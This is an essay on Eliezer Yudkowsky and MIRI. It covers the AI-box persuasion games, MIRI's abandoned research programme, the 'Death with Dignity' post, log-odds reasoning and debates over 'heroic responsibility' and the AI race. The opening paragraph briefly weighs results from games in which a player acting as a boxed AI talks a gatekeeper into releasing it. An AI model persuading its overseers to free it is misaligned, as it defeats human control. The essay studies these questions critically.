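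A single honest win refutes the claim that nobody who has resolved to refuse can be persuaded, but five games can't show much more. Three wins out of five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, with 95% confidence. Both losses came in the three high-stakes games, but two losses would both fall there 30% of the time even if the money made no difference. The gatekeepers were also volunteers, and because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't judge what persuaded them or whether it would work on a trained guard.

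The games are even weaker evidence for the method. Yudkowsky concedes that winning them never looked impossible to him, only to other people. He also lost some games despite a desperate effort, and he reports those losses as a warning.

### The research that "largely failed"

Alignment looked impossible to Yudkowsky too, which made MIRI's own research a better test. By MIRI's account, its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It spent several years building a community interested in the problem, then moved to mathematical research in 2013. In 2017 it began a new programme that involved more engineering, and it kept much of the work private.

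Yudkowsky complained in a 2018 post, "On Doing the Improbable", that most people need far too much faith in a project before they will stick with it. Two years later, he and his colleagues had lost most of their hope in MIRI's new research programme. The part that had most excited Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train today's neural networks. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quotes Soares as saying that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* that it was scaling back the research and looking for new approaches.

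Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, defended this kind of failure in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. He called a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet" although it produced essentially nothing. He may have meant the 2017 programme or something that followed it. He also said that people at MIRI seem to be well calibrated when they estimate a project's chance of working. Outsiders can't tell whether this was a good bet that lost without seeing the odds MIRI gave beforehand, which Sabien did not supply.

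### Was "Death with Dignity" a joke?

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that MIRI had not solved it but at least knew that it hadn't. He suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to work out what is true. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, gave a clearer answer in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He said that the title was a joke, since expecting to fail is not a strategy, and that the April Fool's reply was one too. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, although Yudkowsky did not mean phrases like "0%" literally.

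Bensinger added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its researchers to share this outlook. Five of them had answered his survey about a year earlier and estimated the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

### Measuring progress in log odds

Yudkowsky defines dignity in terms of humanity's log odds of survival, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from 1% to 2% moves the odds from 1/99 to 1/49 and adds about one bit, while going from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06 bits. Someone who thinks humanity's chance is 0.1% can therefore see progress on this scale that would barely change the percentage.

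If you know exactly how each plan would change the chance of survival, you will choose the same plan whether you maximise log odds or probability, because one rises whenever the other does. The choices can differ when a plan is a gamble. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A safe plan would certainly raise it to 2%, while a risky one is equally likely to change it to 5% or to 0.1%.

| Choice | Expected chance of survival | Expected log odds (bits) |
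|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1% | −6.63 |
| Safe plan | 2% | −5.61 |
| Risky plan | 2.55% | −7.11 |

The risky plan is equally likely to give humanity a 5% or a 0.1% chance of survival, which makes the overall chance 2.55%. If those numbers are right, a person who wants humanity to survive should take the risk, even though the plan is worse than doing nothing when measured by log odds.

Log odds are also a poor guide to how hard to work. Going from 1% to 2% adds as much to the chance of survival as going from 50% to 51%, but it counts as about 18 times as many bits. One more bit adds about 17 percentage points at 50%, and only about one at 1%. Yudkowsky seems to see this, because he says he fought hardest when survival looked to be around 50% and has eased off since. In practice he uses probability to decide how much effort to make and log odds to keep up morale.

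### Why not try something desperate?

According to Yudkowsky, people with desperate plans rarely estimate their odds correctly. He imagines someone who reasons that if his scheme can't work, everybody will die anyway, so he may as well assume that it can. Such people usually go on to assume away other unwelcome facts, and are soon planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. If three independent assumptions each have a one-in-ten chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand.

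Yudkowsky doesn't expect mistakes to cancel out. When engineers are fundamentally wrong about rockets, their rocket explodes even sooner than they feared, rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel. He would give a plan that looked certain to him perhaps a 50% chance of working, and a plan that looked 40% likely to work no chance. Good luck may still come, but probably not the kind that a particular plan needs. He wants people to keep facing the facts so that they are ready to use whatever luck does come.

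Yudkowsky thinks unethical plans fail in much the same way. Someone who wants to rob a bank for the poor imagines the poor receiving the money and forgets about getting caught or damaging public trust. Lying about how much hope there is might bring in donations, but if a real opportunity came along, the liars would need other people's help and nobody would believe them.

One reader objected that a person who values human survival above everything else should break a rule for even a tiny increase in its chances. Another replied that people who think they have found such a gain are usually wrong, often even about whether the plan helps at all. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who proposes such a plan, but it doesn't prove that no such plan exists.

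### Playing to your outs

Many readers accepted the reasoning but disliked the slogan. The commenter AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity "die with dignity" amounted emotionally to giving up. AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future, and complained that the attitude was the opposite of the one Yudkowsky had given the hero of HPMOR. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by imagining someone who devotes his life to building a time machine and can't bear to admit that it won't work. If he could admit it, he might invent something useful instead. Bensinger liked both positions. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against wishful thinking and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that people should use whichever attitude works for them.

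Jeffrey Ladish proposed a different name for Yudkowsky's strategy in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still win you a game you are losing. Good players play so that they will win if they draw it, without pretending that they probably will. Ladish says the strategy is the same, but the new name suggests playing rather than dying.

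One commenter on Ladish's post pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Magic players know what is in their deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs. A person who thinks he has found the only one may ruin others he never noticed, for instance by buying time in a way that does lasting damage. Ladish answered that people without a real out should look for one, and that he didn't know of any himself. He worried more about people failing to produce good plans than about people producing dangerous ones, and said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans was sapping their motivation. The commenter replied that doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many helpful ones. Ladish accepted that as a legitimate concern.

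### Did Yudkowsky abandon his earlier advice?

Yudkowsky did not change his advice about belief. In both years he tells people to face the reasons for failure and to distrust clever shortcuts. In 2008 he had already called knowing when to lose hope an important skill.

But in 2008 the only goal Yudkowsky accepted was solving the problem, whereas in 2022 he tells readers not to set their hearts on survival and to value each small improvement in its chances. He had warned in the earlier essay that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard, and AI_WAIFU made a similar argument against him.

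The best defence of Yudkowsky's later position is that his circumstances had changed. The 2008 attitude depends on not knowing whether you will win, and by 2022 he thought he knew he would lose. He would not adopt a more hopeful belief for the sake of morale, so he changed what he told people to hope for. This is consistent, but it gives up the intention to win as a source of motivation.

His certainty is also open to an objection he used to make to other people. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought the failures so far were little evidence that alignment was hopeless, because by their estimate only 10 to 20 people had ever formed their own line of attack on it, many of them starting from similar ideas. Physicists, by comparison, spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

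### MIRI and Yudkowsky since 2022

Yudkowsky had also predicted in the 2022 post that nobody would listen, which proved too pessimistic. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, MIRI found the public and policymakers more willing to discuss human extinction than it had expected. In 2023 it turned to policy and communications, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this very unlikely to succeed but knew of no better plan. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that humans should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run. MIRI's change of course is a fair example of what Yudkowsky recommends in the 2022 post, because it was ready to use luck it had not foreseen.

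Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that members of the US Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, though it was not yet clear whether they would act on it. By then MIRI had drafted an international agreement and was doing only a little alignment research.

Donors have backed the new strategy. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, short of its $6 million target but more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, roughly tripling MIRI's reserves. Yudkowsky, who in 2008 still hoped to build a Friendly AI himself, published "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction" in April 2026.

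Yudkowsky has not gone back to the language of intending to win, but he describes something similar when he explains how he copes. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he says that he finds the character driven mad by approaching doom a cliché, that he remembers the end of the world is not about him, and that he simply decides to stay sane. He explains this decision by describing how he gets out of bed. He pictures himself rising in a few seconds and lets the picture guide his body. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and does not tell himself that he is more likely to get up than experience suggests. In 2008 he similarly told people to intend to succeed without raising their estimate of success.

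Yudkowsky expects almost nobody to be able to copy these methods, and his only evidence for them is his own introspection. One reader thought they also left out something important: people whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world may have no idea what to do once they believe it is ending, even if they decide not to go mad.

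## What is "heroic responsibility", and has it helped or harmed AI safety?

"Heroic responsibility" is Yudkowsky's term for treating an outcome as yours to secure even after you have done your assigned part. He introduces it in chapter 75 of HPMOR, where Harry and Hermione argue about bullying at their school. Hermione says the responsible thing would have been to tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry answers that if another girl gets hurt, it is still Hermione's fault, whoever is in charge, and that "even trying your best isn't an excuse". *Heroic Responsibility*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it onto others.

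A person can reject the need for a hero license, which is permission to start, without accepting heroic responsibility, which is a duty to finish. The younger Eliezer in Yudkowsky's "Hero Licensing" does this. When the Stranger tells him he will still be writing HPMOR in 2014, he asks why he hasn't given up. Conversely, a fully qualified senior doctor may believe that her duty ends once she has written the referral.

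A later LessWrong essay, also called *Heroic Responsibility*, explains the idea using a car dealership as an example. A customer returns a faulty car, and the sales, legal, garage and finance departments pass the complaint around because handling it is nobody's job. The owner has to take it on, since the business will suffer if nobody does. The owner also has to step in when an employee or an outside agency forgets to send out the advertisements.

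Several readers objected that there is nothing heroic about an owner looking after their own business. One suggested E. D. Morel as an example instead. Morel worked for a shipping company in 1891 and noticed that it carried guns and manacles to the Congo and brought back rubber. He realized that people were using the guns to take the rubber by force, and he set out to stop them, although it wasn't his job.

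Another reader pointed out that the world has countless problems nobody is going to solve, and asked whether each of us must solve them all. The best answer was that heroic responsibility is "a thing you decide on". This reading makes the idea bearable, but it is milder than what Harry tells Hermione. It also gives no reason to choose one problem over another.

### Whose fault is it?

As a statement about blame, "it's always your fault" is false. One reader of the essay pointed to the Shapley value, an exact mathematical method for dividing credit or blame within a group. It averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could have formed. Suppose five people see a fire starting, and any one of them could prevent $100 of damage at a cost of $30. The Shapley value gives each of them $20 of the credit for putting it out.

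If all five compare their $20 share with the $30 cost, nobody acts. If all five behave as though everything depended on them, they spend $150 to save $100, which is worse than doing nothing. The best outcome is a gain of $70, when exactly one acts. The essay allows for this by making a problem yours if nobody else is going to solve it. Harry leaves that condition out, and much of the trouble people report with heroic responsibility comes from forgetting it.

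### Good systems or individual heroes?

The condition is hard to apply inside an organisation that mostly works. A nurse who writes as Swimmer963 made this point in a 2014 post, "A Discussion of Heroic Responsibility". She quotes Scott Alexander on his time as a hospital intern. He takes an odd test result to a specialist, who orders a scan without knowing how it works. A technician does the scan with only a vague idea why, another specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and a nurse gives it. None of them understands the whole case, yet the patient improves.

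In the comments she described one of her patients, a 600-pound man with a failing heart. Doctors would normally have put him on a ventilator by about the third day, but he would probably then have spent six months in hospital, so the doctor had a good reason to wait. A nurse who felt that his survival depended on her alone might have wrongly fought that decision.

Swimmer963 predicted that if people in ordinary jobs adopted heroic responsibility, they would get in one another's way and 99% would quit within a year. She decided not to recommend it to her fellow nurses, although she had accepted it herself and expected to leave nursing because of it. One commenter added that it would destroy accountability, because if everyone is responsible for everything and Alice makes a mistake, Bob, Carol and Dan are also to blame for not stopping her.

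Another commenter replied that this applies the idea too narrowly, because a person who is responsible for everything is also responsible for keeping the hospital running, and should let colleagues make mistakes when interrupting them would do more harm. This makes the idea consistent, but a nurse who follows it will nearly always do what her job description already required. The commenters also discussed organisations that survive only because their staff keep rescuing them. These staff do real good each day, but they may also delay reform by hiding how badly the organisation works.

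Swimmer963 distinguished inventing a technology that improves the world, which only has to happen once, from caring for patients, which has to happen over and over. She doubted that anyone could be heroic about the second kind of task without moving on to its root causes and giving up nursing. The distinction helps explain why heroic responsibility appealed to people in alignment, since Yudkowsky has always seen alignment as the first kind of task, a single problem that somebody must solve before it is too late, with no working system to rely on. Those who expect safety to come from years of testing, monitoring and regulation by many people have more reason to take her worries seriously.

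### What people did with the advice

Yudkowsky gave an example of the idea working. Replying to the nurse's post, he said his "strange concept of responsibility" was why he was building LED lights to treat his wife's winter depression, and why she was spending that winter in Chile. Huge numbers of people have the condition, but he did not see them trying such things. The idea suits this case well because he could see whether each attempt worked, and the couple risked little besides money.

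Another reader of the car dealership essay found the idea "immensely toxic" in a friendship. The friend was threatening suicide and said it would be the reader's fault for not doing enough. The reader got out only by deciding that he was not ultimately responsible, and he noted that staying had not helped the friend either. When someone asked whether it still counts as heroic responsibility if another person pushes it on you, he answered that Harry's words, taken literally, allow no such exception.

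The nurse, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, later wrote "The Importance of Sidekicks", about being told that she owed it to the world to become more ambitious. She replied that heroes need capable helpers, who are also in short supply. The post drew more than 200 comments, including an endorsement and an apology from Yudkowsky. He had never thought people should work without rest. In "Hero Licensing", Pat asks why someone who believes the world is on fire is writing fan fiction, and Eliezer answers that he runs out of mental energy long before he runs out of time.

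Stories like these show that the idea has helped some people and hurt others, but they don't show its overall effect. People with strong feelings are the most likely to comment, and those who burned out and left may never do so. Nobody can observe what the commenters would have done without the idea. The man with the suicidal friend, for example, said he didn't know whether he would have got away sooner if he had never heard of it.

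The evidence about alignment researchers is also personal judgment, though it comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has watched the field since its early days. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he lists several habits that he thinks researchers inherited from Yudkowsky and that harmed the field. One was the plan to build a Friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one, which Yudkowsky is now trying hard to undo. Another is a "gung-ho attitude" to philosophy, the belief that alignment researchers can solve its hard problems along the way because academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs. Dai compares AI companies without philosophers to a company building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He admits that Yudkowsky's influence helped him by bringing him readers who took his ideas seriously.

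One reply to Dai warned that researchers who demand perfect foundations will never get anywhere, because every useful idea is half-formed at first. This is a fair defence of attempting hard problems, but it doesn't address another of Dai's complaints, that early safety advocates said too little about the chance that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. He fears that a movement built around solving such problems gives its members careers and reputations that depend on having a solution, making it harder to agree on a pause.

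A similar argument took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. A speaker at a retreat for organisers of its university groups read out Harry's speech and said the movement needed more of this spirit. The speaker thought its members worried too much about mistakes and too little about missed opportunities, especially since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The speaker condemned what FTX had done but regretted the loss of its ambition.

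One reader, who often feels heroic responsibility, said the idea's record looked bad even leaving FTX aside. The reader argued that 100 people who each solve 1% of a problem solve all of it, while 100 people who each try to solve the whole problem and manage 0.01% solve only 1% between them. The reader also thought that people with this attitude cut corners, undervalue management and maintenance, and talk themselves into bets by imagining a 1% chance of success when the real figure is nearer 0.0001%.

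The speaker answered that taking too little responsibility does far more damage, but people overlook that damage because it comes from inaction. The speaker also knew of nobody who had left a useful job because it would not solve everything. Neither counted cases, but they disagreed less by the end. The critic agreed that the wider world would be better if it thought more like effective altruists, and was only advising people who already did. The speaker accepted that those people can take responsibility too far. Both positions make sense if advice to take more responsibility helps people who take too little and harms those who already take too much, though the second group may be more likely to seek it out.

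### Does it help to justify the AI race?

In 2025 Dai made the more serious charge that heroic responsibility, or something like it that did not come from Yudkowsky, is helping drive several companies to race towards superintelligence without the public's consent, each thinking or saying it is trying to save the world. He took up another reader's point that if many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values can ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Dai thought the same was true of people with biased beliefs.

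His example was the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. If Altman believed that the board was obstructing his mission, heroic responsibility would seem to justify or even require fighting back. One commenter saw nothing unusual in this, since any founder may resist a board legally and openly. But board members who thought Altman was the danger would have had the same duty to win. When both sides believe they must win, neither has a reason to accept a decision that goes against it, even though a board exists to make decisions that the loser accepts.

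Some readers doubted that the heads of AI companies feel heroic responsibility. One had the impression that Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, were seeking power and influence rather than taking responsibility for the world. Dai asked how anyone could tell the difference, and whether it matters if power corrupts most people anyway. The reader answered that responsible people keep working on a problem after others give up, and that they turn down money and prestige that would not help them solve it, while people who want power change causes as fashions change.

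The reader added that responsible people often choose narrow kinds of power. An engineer monitoring a missile-warning system can use the position for only a few things, while a billionaire can do almost anything and so attracts far more people hoping to use him. These signs are sensible, but most take years to appear, and a company may have built something dangerous by then.

Dai also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase, had himself proposed building a Friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. Dai thought that if even Yudkowsky had misapplied his own idea, people should find out what went wrong before teaching it to others. The reader replied that building an AI wasn't an obvious way to gain money or status at the time. That may show that Yudkowsky wasn't seeking power, but it doesn't answer Dai, who also worried about people who sincerely want to help but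 are wrong about how.

Other defenders said Dai had misread the idea, because Yudkowsky's version forbids breaking ethical rules. One cited a character in a later Yudkowsky story whose "deontology is not for sale at the price point of failure", where "deontology" means moral rules that hold whatever the consequences. The same commenter cited chapter 93 of HPMOR, in which McGonagall reflects that in an extreme case one must do what is right "no matter the cost to yourself". The commenter thought starting a company to join a race that everyone may lose looked like the opposite.

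Yudkowsky's warnings against desperate and unethical plans support this reading. But he scattered these limits through other essays and stories, while in the speech people quote, Harry tells Hermione that following the school rules is no excuse. McGonagall also includes "breaking your bounds" among the things one may have to do. Anyone who knows the idea only from these passages could easily miss the limits.

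Another commenter suggested that heroic responsibility should include a rule against doing things that some sizeable group would consider very harmful on balance, but conceded that this might be too subtle in practice. Dai called the rule untried and possibly unworkable. He would rather rely on existing protections, such as boards, informed consent and the separation of powers, and he thinks heroic responsibility weakens them. People who praise someone for ignoring a board in a good cause will find it harder to object when somebody else does it in a bad one. The commenter doubted that the existing protections do much to restrain AI companies.

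That doubt is reasonable, but weak protections are a reason to strengthen them, and Dai's argument about praise still applies. He is less convincing on cause and effect. He broadens the charge to include attitudes that did not come from Yudkowsky, which weakens the case that spreading Yudkowsky's idea made much difference. In a related discussion, one reader doubted that MIRI's plan to build its own AI had sped up the race much. DeepMind's founders probably never saw MIRI as a rival, and they followed a very different technical path.

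*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025) makes a simpler criticism, that people can take heroic responsibility for bad goals as well as good ones. Martin Luther King took it for civil rights and Osama bin Laden for global jihad. Campaigners for new housing may feel it just as strongly as the neighbours trying to block them. The essay therefore advises people to ask whether a goal is right before cheering on the person pursuing it. One reader still considered such determination a sign of moral strength, but thought people are to blame if they don't check carefully whether they are right.

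### When one mistaken person is enough

Careful checking by each person may not protect a group. Suppose five people could each take a harmful step, such as releasing a dangerous technology, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty people, it rises to about 88%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. To reduce the risk for five people to 10%, each would need an error rate of only about 2%.

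Requiring three of the five to agree before taking the step lowers the chance of a harmful mistake to below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would lower it further, but then any one person could block a good step by mistake. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the group would reject a good step 41% of the time. A majority vote avoids most errors of both kinds, which supports Dai's preference for boards. As with averaging guesses, the benefit shrinks when members share the same biases.

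The same arithmetic supports attempting research when a failed attempt mostly hurts the researcher. If five people try different approaches to alignment and each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is also about 41%. They don't need a vote on who may try, and one person's failure doesn't cancel another's success. Yudkowsky's advice to attempt the impossible is strongest here, provided people choose approaches different enough to fail independently.

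For actions that can harm everyone, it matters why nobody else has acted. Suppose a step is as likely to be good as bad, and each person who studies it judges it correctly 90% of the time. If only you have studied it and you think it is good, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is. If four other people have also studied it and judged it bad, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is bad. Yudkowsky's theory of civilizational inadequacy mostly describes the first situation, in which nobody else has looked because nobody gains by looking. Someone who feels heroic responsibility could easily mistake the second situation for the first, since nobody else is acting in either.

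Some projects belong to both categories. A researcher who publishes a discovery or founds a laboratory may at first risk only their own time but later put everyone at risk. When OpenAI launched in 2015, its founders said they wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity as a whole, but Yudkowsky has since written that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".
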